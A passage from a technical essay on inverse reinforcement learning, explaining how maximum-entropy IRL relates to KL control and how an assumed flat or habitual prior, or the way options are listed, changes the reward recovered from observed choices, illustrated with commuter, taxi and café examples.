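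The formulas agree when the default distribution is uniform over *paths*, which choosing uniformly at each junction does not guarantee. Suppose a driver at home can take a direct road to work or drive into the old town, where either of two streets leads to work. All roads have a reward of zero. Ziebart's formula gives each of the three routes a probability of 1/3. A driver who chooses uniformly at each junction takes the direct road half the time and each old-town street a quarter of the time. A KL-control agent with that default does the same, because all the rewards are zero.

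If every path has L steps and every junction offers n options, the random driver takes each path with probability (1/n)ᴸ, so the two models match exactly. They can differ when path lengths vary or some junctions have more exits than others.

Snoswell and colleagues avoid the condition by changing the reference. They give each path a weight q(ζ) equal to the product of the transition probabilities along it, with no factor for the driver's choices. On a deterministic road map q(ζ) = 1 for every possible path, so the three routes have a total weight of 3 and q is not a probability distribution. The KL formula still works:

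KL(P‖q) = Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) = −H(P).

Minimising divergence from this reference is therefore the same as maximising entropy, whatever the lengths of the paths. With random transitions, the derivation from feature counts is the same, except that the condition for each path has an extra term, log q(ζ). The result is P(ζ) = q(ζ) exp(θ · f(ζ))/Z, the 2008 path formula with its transition probabilities.

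Dividing the weights by 3 gives each route a probability of 1/3. Two of the three routes pass through the old town, so a driver who follows this reference by default goes there on two mornings in three. This driver chooses evenly among whole routes, not among the options at each junction. Snoswell and colleagues note that the reference amounts to a uniform baseline policy when paths have equal length. Each step must also offer the same number of options.

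### The equivalence when chance intervenes

On a road map, choosing a turn also means choosing the next place. KL control assumes that the agent always has this kind of control over its next state. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) lists as a formal assumption that the agent specifies the state transitions rather than an action. The assumption doesn't hold for a taxi driver at the airport, who can choose whether to wait but not whether a long trip turns up.

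The divergence of a path from its reference splits into two parts, one for the agent's choices and one for changes to the transition probabilities. The path formula penalizes both with weight λ. For the wait at the airport, the agent in the path formula raises the probability of the long trip to 94%, which gives an average return of 4.71 and a divergence penalty of 1.96. The difference, 2.76 when computed from unrounded values, is the inflated value of waiting that the 2008 recursion produced.

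The 2010 model forbids the second kind of change. The agent controls only π(a|s), the prior p(a|s) is a distribution over actions, and the transitions keep their real probabilities. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σ_t γᵗ [r(s_t, a_t) − λ KL(π(·|s_t)‖p(·|s_t))].

The same step of completing a KL divergence as before solves this problem. With Q(s, a) defined as in the soft Bellman equations, the solution is

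V(s) = λ log Σ_a p(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a|s) = p(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

With λ = 1 and a weight of 1 on every action, these are the soft Bellman equations of maximum causal entropy. Inverting this control problem therefore gives the 2010 method, with no condition on paths or environments. Levine derives the same equations by starting from the path problem and then holding the transitions fixed.

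If the flat weights are replaced by a true uniform distribution, p(a|s) = 1/n, the two problems again match only under certain conditions. Each step is then worth λ log n less than it is to the maximum-entropy agent, because the KL divergence from a uniform distribution is log n minus the entropy. If n is the same in every state, and trips either all have the same number of steps or never end, the deduction is the same for every policy and doesn't change the optimal one. If trips can end early, each extra step adds another deduction, so the agent favors shorter trips. In the old-town example, the random driver takes the direct road more than 1/3 of the time because the detour has one more junction with two options, which lowers its value by log 2 ≈ 0.69. Adding λ log n to the reward for each step would make the two problems match again.

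Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the causal agent also maximizes ordinary reward, without any penalty, subject to a cap on its total expected divergence from a random walk. A cap of zero forces the random walk, and a very high cap leaves a perfectly rational agent. They object that the standard model applies one temperature in every state, although a taxi driver may choose more carefully in some parts of a city than in others, and they extend the method to fit a separate weight for each state.

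### What the equivalence is good for

Ziebart and colleagues derived their model to estimate probabilities. Dvijotham and Todorov point out that nobody had known which control problem it inverted, or whether there was one. The equivalence with KL control identifies that problem, so an analyst can read the fitted weights as the rewards of someone who follows a flat default and is penalized for departing from it. The equivalence does not show that taxi drivers behave this way, but it makes the assumption explicit enough to dispute.

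Dvijotham and Todorov immediately disputed the uniform default, calling it "particularly problematic" for physical systems, whose natural motion a good controller exploits. Some walking robots, for example, let their legs swing forward under gravity. An analyst who assumes that every motion is equally natural would mistake this for a strong preference for leg swinging. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about people online, whose activity is far from uniform even when they have no goal.

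The equivalence also led to a faster algorithm. Maximum-entropy IRL has to solve the forward problem again after every adjustment of the weights, because the likelihood depends on the partition function. Dvijotham and Todorov's OptV avoids this by estimating the values first and the rewards afterwards. At λ = 1, KL control gives each observed move from s to s′ the log probability

log p(s′|s) + V(s′) − log Σ_x p(x|s) exp V(x),

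where the sum runs over all possible next states x. The first term is known. Added up over the data, the rest is a concave function of the values, so any local maximum is global, and it depends only on how often the agent entered and left each state. Newton's method finds the best V. The linear Bellman equation then gives the rewards directly:

r(s) = V(s) − log Σ_x p(x|s) exp V(x).

In the three-outcome example, an analyst who sees probabilities of 16%, 42% and 42% divides each by 1/3 and takes the logarithm, which gives −0.76, 0.24 and 0.24. The bad outcome is correctly rated worse by 1.

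Dvijotham and Todorov also wrote OptQ, a version that searches over the rewards directly, and showed that maximum-entropy IRL is a special case of it. OptQ has to solve the forward problem at every step. If each state has its own free value or reward, OptV and OptQ give the same results.

They compared the methods on grid worlds with obstacles. Each action moved the agent to a chosen neighbouring square with probability 0.9 and otherwise to another neighbour. The demonstrator was an ordinary optimal planner, so they first had to approximate its problem by a KL-control problem whose passive dynamics were uniform over the possible next squares. OptV and the maximum-entropy method then recovered the same values, but the maximum-entropy method took about 20 times as long. The policy that OptV inferred had a cost 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above on a grid of size 40.

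The conditions were favourable because all the algorithms received the exact visiting frequencies of the optimal policy, as if from unlimited data, and the discount of 0.5 reduced a cost ten steps away to about a thousandth of its size. Two older algorithms, one by Abbeel and Ng and the other by Umar Syed and colleagues, recovered the policy exactly but returned no cost function. No theorem guarantees that approximating an ordinary problem by KL control works well, so the evidence is experimental. In Todorov's machine-repair problem, for example, the approximate policy was 0.9% worse than the optimum, while a random policy was 64% worse.

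OptV did best where the demonstrator was a KL-control agent. In balancing a pendulum upright, it matched the optimal policy almost perfectly, with an average cost of 13.06, against 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and 57.21 for Syed's. Part of that gap arose because the researchers gave the older methods a coarse list of actions to shorten their running times. On a second pendulum task, with only 12,000 recorded moves, OptV with a separate value for every state did "quite poorly". An extended version that represented the values with ten adjustable bump-shaped functions came close to the true values.

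Fitting values instead of rewards makes behaviour harder to explain. Tolls and left turns are natural features of a reward, but the value of a place depends on everything that may happen after it, so closing a road can change it. Dvijotham and Todorov suggest fitting the values first and then regressing the resulting rewards on features of interest.

They also say that in KL control, unlike in ordinary problems, the policy determines the rewards uniquely. This assumes that the analyst knows the prior and that rewards belong to states, not actions. Even then, the states must be well connected. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if, from some common state, one action can lead to the first and another action to the second. States joined by a chain of such links also count as linked. For discounted entropy-maximising agents in a deterministic environment, they prove that behaviour determines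 a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. The commute fails this test because the bridge and the tunnel are linked to each other but not to home or work. The record therefore determines the difference between the rewards of the bridge and the tunnel, but not their common level.

### Does the path formula assume a short-sighted driver?

Cao and colleagues raise an objection to the path formula that, if correct, would undermine the whole equivalence. Each step contributes a factor exp(r(s, a)), which looks like the policy of a driver who considers only the immediate reward of each turn. A driver who looks ahead would also consider the value of the next state. They conclude that many IRL methods tacitly assume a "myopic" demonstrator, whose value function is the same in every state.

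In the commute example, the turn for the bridge has an immediate reward of −2 and the turn for the tunnel −4. A driver who considered only these immediate rewards, with softmax noise, would choose the bridge 88% of the time. The path formula gives 73%, which matches a driver who counts the whole trip.

The reason is the same cancellation as in KL control. When transitions are deterministic and γ = 1, a driver who looks ahead chooses a turn with probability

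π(a|s) = exp(r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)).

Multiplying these along a trip gives exp(R(ζ) + V(end) − V(start)), because each intermediate value is added on entering a place and subtracted on leaving it. All trips start at home, where V = log Z, and end at work, where V = 0, so the product is exp(R(ζ))/Z. The values need not be constant for this to work. Here they are −4.69 at home, −3 at the bridge, −2 at the tunnel and 0 at work. Cao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the path formula is consistent with their forward-looking agent when transitions are deterministic. The objection therefore fails as a general claim about maximum-entropy IRL.

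It does matter when the cancellation is incomplete, for example when a record stops in the middle of trips. The value of the stopping point then remains in the formula, and an analyst who ignores it treats all stopping points as equally good. A model fitted this way to ten-minute clips describes a driver who plans only to the end of the clip.

Discounting also leaves a remainder, because each intermediate place now contributes γV(s) − V(s), or −(1 − γ)V(s). In the commute with γ = 0.9, this adds 0.3 to the bridge route and 0.2 to the tunnel route, making the totals −4.7 and −5.8. An analyst who fits the undiscounted path formula to this driver would infer a difference of 1.1 between the routes instead of 1. The inferred difference is 1.5 at γ = 0.5, and 2 at γ = 0, when the driver really is short-sighted. Putting discounted rewards into the path formula, as Snoswell and colleagues do, solves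 the problem here because the driver makes only one choice. On a longer route, it describes a different agent, one that discounts rewards but not the penalty for leaving the default and therefore behaves more and more randomly as the trip goes on.

Random transitions cause the most trouble. Cao and colleagues consider an analyst who fits the path formula with a separate free reward for every action in every state at every time. The best fit reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly, and the fitted reward is, up to a constant for each time step,

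r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s),

which at λ = 1 is just log π(a|s). This is the reward that merely restates the observed probabilities, and under it every state has the same value. The analyst has turned a driver who plans ahead into one who has no need to.

The airport driver waits on 38% of days, so this analyst would assign a reward of log 0.38 ≈ −0.97 to waiting, log 0.62 ≈ −0.47 to taking the fare, and zero to the long trip. If the odds of a long trip rose to one in two, the model would still predict waiting on 38% of days, while the real driver would wait on 82%. Switching to the causal model alone would not prevent this error, because the log-probabilities fit any behaviour there too. The analyst also has to attach the reward to the trip instead of to waiting, an assumption the analyst cannot confirm from the driver's choices at the old odds.

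## How the assumed prior changes the recovered reward

Under a flat prior, taking the logarithm of the observed probabilities gives a reward that fits any behaviour. Every other prior also has a reward that fits, and the rewards recovered under two different priors can rank the same options in opposite orders.

### Solving for the reward

In KL control, the agent takes each action with probability

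π(a|s) = p(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Dividing by the prior and taking logarithms gives λ log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q(s, a) is the reward plus the discounted average value of the next state,

r(s, a) = λ log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) prove this inversion formula in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, assuming the agent never takes an action that has probability 0 under the default. The log-ratio is positive for actions the demonstrator takes more often than the default would, and negative for actions it takes less often. The other two terms together form a shaping term.

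Cao and colleagues proved that when the prior is flat, with p equal to 1 everywhere, exactly one reward produces the observed behaviour for any chosen soft value V. The same construction works for any prior. Substituting the formula into the equation for the soft value gives λ log Σ_a p(a|s) (π(a|s)/p(a|s)) exp(V(s)/λ). The prior cancels and the policy's probabilities sum to 1, which leaves V(s).

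Cao and colleagues explain the freedom by counting. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. Each state's probabilities sum to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free, one for each state. The commute has four stretches of road and one observed probability, the 73% for the bridge. The three free numbers are the values of home, the bridge and the tunnel. Setting them to −4.69, −3 and −2 returns the original rewards. For example, the reward for the turn to the bridge is the log of 0.73, plus the value of home, minus the value of the bridge, or −0.31 − 4.69 + 3 = −2.

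The count takes the prior as known. If it is unknown, the ambiguity grows, as three possible defaults for the same commuter show:

| Assumed default (bridge / tunnel) | Log-ratio for the bridge | Log-ratio for the tunnel | Inferred advantage of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.38 | −0.62 | 1.0 |
| 73% / 27% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% / 90% | 1.99 | −1.21 | 3.2 |

No choice of V reconciles these answers, because shaping changes the total of both routes by the same amount.

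The condition on zero probabilities matters when someone has never considered an option. Suppose a ferry also runs to work, but the commuter has never heard of it. Its default probability is then 0, so any reward for the ferry fits the record. An analyst who assumes a flat default gives the ferry as much weight as the bridge. If none of the 100 recorded trips is by ferry, the analyst infers a strong dislike of it, and the best-fitting reward is minus infinity.

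### Exchanging habit for reward

At each step, the agent's score for taking action a is r(s, a) − λ log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)), which is the same as

[r(s, a) + λ log p(a|s)] − λ log π(a|s).

The reward r and the prior p affect a policy's score only through the sum r + λ log p. Replacing p with another prior p′ that allows the same actions, and adding λ log(p/p′) to the reward, leaves every policy's score, and therefore the best policy, unchanged. Because of this exchange rule, behaviour determines only r + λ log p, up to shaping.

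Because log p′ is zero for a flat prior, an analyst who assumes one recovers the demonstrator's reward plus λ log p, where p is the demonstrator's real default. Habitually taking an action therefore raises its recovered reward, and habitually avoiding it lowers that reward. The same rule accounts for the extra λ log n per step that made the uniform and flat models match in the old-town example, where the effect was harmless.

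Even when the reward is built from features, it can absorb a habit that belongs in the prior if the features can express that habit. The Pittsburgh taxi model, for example, had features for the kind of turn. If drivers go straight by default, the fitted weights on turns combine a dislike of turning with λ times the log-odds of that default.

In his tutorial, Levine uses the exchange rule to simplify the forward problem. He assumes a uniform prior over actions and notes that this loses no generality, because the reward can absorb any other prior. He treats methods that penalise an agent for moving too far from its previous policy the same way, by adding λ times the action's log-probability under that policy to the reward.

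This is harmless in control, where an engineer chooses both the reward and the prior and needs only the resulting behaviour. In inference, the analyst starts from the behaviour and can recover only the sum. If the sum favours the tunnel by 1.2, the driver could prefer the tunnel by 1.2 and have no habit, or prefer the bridge by 1 but have a strong habit of taking the tunnel.

Changing the environment does not separate the two drivers. Diverting the tunnel turn to the bridge exposed the shaped reward, but it would not expose a wrong prior if the habit belongs to the turn itself, because λ log p stays attached to the same action wherever that action leads. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments, or two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant, but if the demonstrator has an unknown default, those data determine only r + λ log p up to a constant.

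### A habit that reverses a preference

Suppose the commuter's total rewards are again −5 for the bridge and −6 for the tunnel, but the default is to take the tunnel nine days in ten. At λ = 1, the bridge has a weight of 0.1 × e¹ ≈ 0.27 against 0.9 for the tunnel, so the commuter takes the bridge on 23% of days.

An analyst who knows the habit computes log(0.23/0.1) − log(0.77/0.9) ≈ 1 and recovers the preference for the bridge. With a flat prior, the result is log(0.23/0.77) ≈ −1.2, so the commuter appears to prefer the tunnel. The habit contributes log(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2 to this result, which outweighs the preference of 1. A weaker habit of 73/27 for the tunnel would cancel the preference, and the commuter would split the trips evenly.

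Suppose a self-driving car learns the commuter's reward and picks the route every morning. If it learns with a flat prior, it always takes the tunnel, for a reward of −6 per trip. That is worse than the −5.77 the commuter averaged by mixing routes without the car. If it learns with the right prior, it always takes the bridge, for a reward of −5.

Trip records would not reveal the mistake. Both models predict the bridge on 23% of days, and they keep agreeing after the diversion. They disagree when the habit no longer applies or the noise changes:

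| Situation | Bridge trips predicted with a flat prior | Bridge trips predicted with the 90/10 habit |
|---|---|---|
| The usual commute | 23% | 23% |
| The tunnel turn now leads to the bridge | 45% | 45% |
| A similar bridge and tunnel in a new city, where the commuter has no habit | 23% | 73% |
| The commuter chooses more carefully (λ = 0.5) | 8% | 45% |

In the second row, the percentages are for the turn towards the bridge. The last row differs because a lower λ reduces the influence of the habit but magnifies differences in reward. If the tunnel's apparent advantage were a real preference, lowering λ would lead to more tunnel trips. Measuring choices at two known values of λ could therefore distinguish a preference from a habit.

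The habit model also assumes that the commuter gains nothing from keeping to the habit. If leaving the usual route only takes planning and attention, a self-driving car removes that effort, and the bridge is better by 1. But the commuter may feel uneasy on an unfamiliar road even as a passenger, in which case the KL penalty still applies when the car drives. The penalty is log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3 for always taking the bridge, for a total of −7.3, and 0.1 for always taking the tunnel, for a total of −6.1. The tunnel is then better by 1.2, exactly the difference recovered with the flat prior. Whether the flat prior leads the car to the wrong route therefore depends on whether the habit comes from effort or unease, and the formula treats both cases alike.

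### When the cost looks unique

Dvijotham and Todorov claim that in KL control the policy determines the rewards uniquely. The one free number per state need not contradict this, because they attach the reward to the state alone. Shaping such a reward usually makes it depend on the action, since different actions lead to states with different potentials.

The inversion formula shows how this restriction uses up the freedom. In KL control, the agent picks the next state directly, and the formula has to give the same reward r(s) for every move out of s. Setting the results for two moves, to x and to y, equal gives

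λ log(π(x|s)/p(x|s)) − λ log(π(y|s)/p(y|s)) = γ (V(x) − V(y)).

Each choice between x and y determines the difference between V(x) and V(y), and enough linked choices determine V up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove the flat-prior version for general transitions. A state-only reward explains the behaviour exactly when some V satisfies all the equations. There are usually more equations than unknown values, so a solution may not exist.

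If no V makes the reward independent of actions, Cao and colleagues suggest using a least-squares fit for V, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small. But the equations for V can also lack a solution because the true prior is not flat. An analyst who goes straight to the least-squares fit would miss this sign that the assumed prior is wrong.

Even when each prior gives a unique reward, that reward depends on the prior. In the three-outcome example, equal default probabilities gave the bad outcome a reward 1 lower than the others. If the bad outcome instead has a default probability of 60% and the others 20% each, the same behaviour implies a reward 1 + log 3 ≈ 2.1 lower.

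Dvijotham and Todorov suggest that future work might try to learn the passive dynamics from the data under further assumptions. An engineer can observe a pendulum's passive dynamics by switching off the motor. But they also recommend the method to cognitive scientists and neuroscientists who want to know a person's actual costs, and these researchers can't switch off a person's control to observe the passive dynamics.

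### Habits as hidden shocks

Economists use the word "shock" for the part of each route's reward that the analyst cannot see. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that maximum causal entropy IRL with a linear reward is equivalent to the economist John Rust's nested fixed-point method from the 1980s, with the same policy and the same gradient. Rust's method assumes that the shocks are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution for every option, so no option has a higher average shock than another.

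That shared average is the flat prior. If the shock to option a is instead m(a) higher on average, with the same spread λ, the choice probabilities are proportional to exp((Q(s, a) + m(a))/λ). Setting m(a) = λ log p(a|s) gives the KL control formula, p(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ). So the commuter with the 90/10 habit behaves exactly like one without habits whose shocks favour the tunnel by 2.2 on average.

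Economists often estimate such averages by adding a constant to each option. They measure the constants relative to one reference option, because only differences matter. SAS's manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* describes an option's constant as the average effect on utility of all the factors the model leaves out. These could include habit, but also a dislike of heights, good radio reception or the look of the river, and the estimated constant does not show which is responsible.

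Economists call the softmax rule a logit model. According to *The Use of Alternative Specific Constants in Choice Modeling*, omitting constants that belong in such a model makes the estimates of the other coefficients inconsistent, so they do not converge to the right values as the data grows.

For example, suppose each minute saved is worth 0.1 to the commuter with the 90/10 habit. On half the days the bridge is 10 minutes faster, and the commuter takes it 23% of the time. On the other half it is 30 minutes faster, and the commuter takes it 69% of the time. A model with a constant recovers the 0.1 exactly. Without the constant, the best fit is about 0.012 per minute, which undervalues the commuter's time by a factor of eight. That model also fits badly, predicting bridge shares of 53% and 59%. Adding the constant fixes both problems, but the analyst still has to decide whether it belongs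 in the reward.

In the shock model, the 2.2 counts as part of the commuter's utility, because the shocks are part of what the commuter gets from a route. An economist would naturally conclude that the commuter likes the tunnel better, for reasons outside the data. In KL control, the same 2.2 is a pull towards the default, which may have nothing to do with how good the tunnel is.

Costly information gives a third explanation. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, model someone who does not know how good each option is and can pay to find out. The price is λ times the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. They prove that the best strategy chooses option i with probability

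P_i = P⁰_i exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P⁰_j exp(v_j/λ),

where v_i is the option's true payoff and P⁰_i is the probability of choosing it before learning anything about today's payoffs. They note that the weights act like an extra payoff of λ log P⁰_i, which is the exchange rule again. But here the weights come from beliefs about payoffs. A commuter who believes that the tunnel is usually faster will often take it without checking, even on days when the bridge is better. A car that knows today's traffic should then ignore the weights and take the faster route.

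The model also justifies a flat prior when nothing distinguishes the options before the person starts gathering information. All the weights are then equal, and the ordinary softmax rule follows. This assumption may suit someone choosing between two unfamiliar roads, but it is a poor description of a commute someone has driven for ten years.

Unlike a fixed habit, the weights in this model also change with the stakes. Multiplying all the payoffs by a factor greater than one has the same effect as dividing the cost of information by that factor. The person then looks more carefully, and the weights change because they are part of the best strategy. An analyst who measured the weights at low stakes and reused them at high stakes would recover the wrong payoffs.

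*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) extends the connection beyond the softmax rule. For a given set of initial beliefs, the choice probabilities of any model with additive shocks can also come from an inattentive person, if the cost of information has a suitable form. We therefore cannot tell from one set of choice probabilities whether the commuter likes the tunnel for hidden reasons or has not checked the bridge.

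### Better estimates of the wrong quantity

Recent statistical work has made softmax rewards much easier to estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces the problem to two standard tasks. The analyst first trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, which gives log π. Many rewards share this policy, so the analyst then fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy μ:

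Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s).

This condition supplies the one missing number for each state. If μ always picks the same action, the condition is the anchor condition used in economics. It can also be based on outcome records, such as those of patients who received standard care. Solving a linear Bellman equation then gives the only reward that satisfies the condition.

The method starts from log π, which assumes a flat prior. An analyst who knew the real prior could use the inversion formula to start from log(π/p) instead and leave the remaining steps unchanged. The anchor alone cannot correct the error from a wrong prior. Even if the analyst correctly anchors the tunnel route at −6, the flat prior gives −7.2 for the bridge instead of the commuter's real reward of −5.

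The same paper proves that an analyst who only wants to compare policies does not need the exact reward. With the transitions and the discount fixed, every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies, so log π can be used as the reward. This theorem depends on the flat prior. For the commuter with the 90/10 habit, the value of always taking the tunnel is 1.2 higher than that of always taking the bridge under log π, but 1 lower under the real reward. The paper acknowledges that the reward it recovers need not be the agent's own.

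van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add confidence intervals. Flexible machine-learning estimates of behaviour tend to be biased in ways that make ordinary intervals too narrow or centre them in the wrong place. They derive corrections that remove this bias to leading order, so the intervals are valid in large samples. One of their targets is the value that agents would obtain if they had to choose again from a smaller set of options.

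For a city deciding whether to close the tunnel, the assumed prior determines whether closing it appears to hurt or help the commuter. The commuter uses the tunnel on 77% of days. With a flat prior, the commuter appears to prefer the tunnel by 1.2, so closing it lowers average reward by 0.92 per trip. With the 90/10 habit as the prior, closing it raises average reward from −5.77 to −5, a gain of 0.77.

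Other recent methods also assume a flat prior. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both model the demonstrator with the standard entropy bonus. The latter takes λ as known and adds a penalty to the likelihood, partly to single out one reward. Knowing λ sets the scale of r + λ log p but does not separate r from λ log p.

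More data does not correct the error from wrongly assuming a flat prior. If the commuter takes the bridge on 23 of 100 days, the flat prior gives a 95% confidence interval for the bridge's advantage of about −1.7 to −0.7. With the same share over 10,000 days, the interval narrows to about −1.25 to −1.16, but the real advantage is +1.

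## A flat prior depends on how the options are listed

An analyst who uses a flat prior must still decide what counts as a separate option. For example, a map can show a dual carriageway as one road or two. This choice does not affect what people want or do, but it changes the recovered reward, even when the list of options is finite.

### A bonus for every listed action

Let u be the uniform distribution over the |A(s)| actions listed in state s. The KL divergence from u is log|A(s)| minus the entropy, so

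λH(π(·|s)) = λ log|A(s)| − λ KL(π(·|s)‖u).

A maximum-entropy agent is therefore a KL-control agent with a uniform prior that collects an extra λ log|A(s)| whenever it acts in state s. At λ = 1, this bonus is 0 where the agent has one action, 0.69 where it has two and 2.3 where it has ten. *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) omits the bonus when it describes maximum-entropy learning as KL control with a uniform prior. Bui and colleagues give each state its own entropy weight μ(s), which makes the bonus μ(s) log|A|, so it varies between states even if they all have the same number of actions.

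The bonus can be large. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, consider an agent that can go straight to its goal or pass through a state with n actions, all of which lead to the goal. Suppose a driver can take a direct road to work or a road to a roundabout with n exits, and all the routes have the same total reward. The n exits add λ log n to the roundabout's soft value, so the model predicts the direct road with probability 1/(n + 1), or 10% for nine exits. If a real driver takes the direct road half the time, an analyst using this model concludes that the reward for taking the road to the roundabout is lower by λ log 9 ≈ 2.2λ.

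Their experiment shows a more extreme effect. An agent starts in one corner of a grid with n dimensions and loses 1 per step until it reaches the opposite corner. It has 2n moves, one up and one down in each dimension, and λ = 0.4. With the ordinary entropy bonus, the expected time to reach the goal becomes very large above six dimensions, because the bonus for moving at random then exceeds the loss of 1 per step. The bonus is 0.4 × log 12 ≈ 0.99 per step in six dimensions and 0.4 × log 14 ≈ 1.06 in seven.

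Mohammadpour and colleagues propose dividing λ by log|A(s)|, so that the largest possible bonus is the same in every state. In the roundabout example, the driver then takes the direct road a third of the time, however many exits the roundabout has. This reduces the roundabout's advantage but doesn't remove it, since a uniform prior at each junction would give the direct road half the trips. The change improved performance on simulated control tasks and a molecule-design task. The Pittsburgh taxi model's fixed cost for each road segment may partly offset the same bonus, because routes with more segments usually pass more junctions.

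### Even over routes or even at each junction

A roundabout with two exits has the same layout as the old-town example, with one direct road and two streets that share an approach. Ziebart and colleagues used a map like this to argue for the equal split that Mohammadpour and colleagues treat as a bias. They objected to the action-based model's split of 50%, 25% and 25% because, under that model, a route competes only with the others still available at each junction, a problem that sequence-model researchers call "label bias". That model's split also depends on the direction of travel. On the way home, all three roads start at work, so a driver who chooses evenly at each junction takes each of them a third of the time.

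The two defaults give different readings of the same trips. The table shows the inferred reward of the old-town approach relative to the direct road, at λ = 1 and with the two streets themselves equally good:

| Observed trips (direct road / first street / second street) | Flat over whole routes | Uniform at each junction |
|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0 | +0.69 |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | −0.69 | 0 |

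If a driver uses each route a third of the time, the driver is indifferent between the routes under the first default, but under the second likes the old-town approach enough to double the odds of taking it. Which default is more accurate depends on how the driver decides. The first is closer for someone who compares the three routes on a phone before leaving, and the second for someone who decides at each junction.

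Closing one of the old-town streets would help to distinguish the two models. For the driver in the first row, the model that is flat over routes predicts that trips through the old town would fall from 67% to 50%, while the junction model predicts no change.

### Coffee in two cups

Suppose a café serves tea and coffee, and a customer who likes them equally orders each half the time. The coffee comes in red or blue cups, and the customer does not care which. If the analyst lists "tea", "coffee in a red cup" and "coffee in a blue cup", the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. With a flat prior, each coffee option then appears worse than tea by log(0.50/0.25) ≈ 0.69. With ten kinds of cup, the gap would be log(0.50/0.05) ≈ 2.3.

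The error also affects predictions. If the café runs out of blue cups, the fitted model gives coffee in the red cup half the weight of tea and predicts that coffee's share falls to a third, but the real customer still orders coffee half the time. Dividing λ by the log of the number of actions doesn't help, because the softmax rule gives options with equal rewards equal probabilities at every temperature.

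A prior with weights of 1/2 for tea and 1/4 for each cup recovers a reward difference of zero. This works for any number of cups as long as their weights add up to 1/2. It follows from the exchange rule, by which halving an option's prior weight has the same effect on behaviour as lowering its reward by λ log 2. But to choose these weights, the analyst must already know that the customer regards the cups as one option.

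Choice theorists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Suppose a commuter travels by car half the time and by red bus half the time, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. Under the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, from which the softmax rule descends, new options leave the odds between car and red bus unchanged. If the commuter likes both colours equally, the rule predicts that the car's share falls to a third, although only the paint has changed. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace criticism of such duplicates to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960.

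### Counting outcomes instead of actions

One remedy is to merge actions that do the same thing. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) replace the usual entropy term, −log π(a|s), with −log of the total probability of all actions that lead to the same next state. In a deterministic world, the average of this term is the entropy over groups of redundant actions, with each group counted once. To find the groups, their algorithm learns to predict which action took the agent from one state to the next, and it treats two actions as redundant if either could have caused the same transition.

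They tested it in a four-room grid where the agent starts at the bottom right and the goal is at the top left. The action list contains several copies of "right", so an agent that chooses uniformly from the list tends to move away from the goal. They report that removing redundancy helps, and is crucial in environments with many redundant actions.

However, the result now depends on how the analyst lists the states. If both old-town streets lead straight to work, they share a next state and count as one action, but they count as two if the map marks a shop halfway along each street.

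The same problem arises in work on GFlowNets, models that build objects such as molecules piece by piece. Researchers want the probability of each finished object to match its reward, however many ways there are to build it. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) explains that maximum-entropy learning gives a distribution over construction paths, so objects with many paths appear too often. The paper corrects this by weighting the paths to each object with probabilities that add up to 1, much as the café prior divides coffee's weight between the cups.

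Equivalent actions within a single step cause a further bias. In an example from *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024), attaching a new node to any of three existing nodes produces the same graph, and counting these as three actions makes that step's weight three times too large. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) corrects the error by rescaling the reward, and recommends that future work state which correction it uses.

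Redundant actions can also make a bad state look attractive. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which entropy in later states leads the agent to choose the wrong action earlier. In a finite version, suppose a good state has ten actions, one worth +1 and nine worth −3, and a bad state has ten actions all worth −1. At λ = 1, the soft value of the good state is log(e + 9e⁻³) ≈ 1.15 and that of the bad state is log(10e⁻¹) ≈ 1.30, so the agent chooses the bad state 54% of the time. The bad state has the higher soft value because the agent can choose at random there without losing reward, whereas in the good state it has to concentrate on one action to do well.

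A uniform prior doesn't correct this, because it lowers both values by log 10. Listing the bad state's ten identical actions as one action does correct it, and the agent then chooses the good state 90% of the time. A preference for states with many options can also be useful, and *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies entropy regularisation as a way to make agents more robustly safe.

### How people treat similar routes

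Merging works when two options are identical, but real routes are similar to varying degrees. Bobu and colleagues propose a model, LESS, that reduces the weight of each option according to how many others resemble it. For a finite list of paths,

P(ζ) ∝ exp(R(ζ)) / Σ_ζ′ s(ζ, ζ′),

where s(ζ, ζ′) measures how similar the features of two paths are, and the sum includes the path itself. Two identical cups of coffee have a sum of 2 each, so each gets half the weight of tea. In the terms of KL control, LESS replaces the flat prior with one that is lower in crowded parts of the list.

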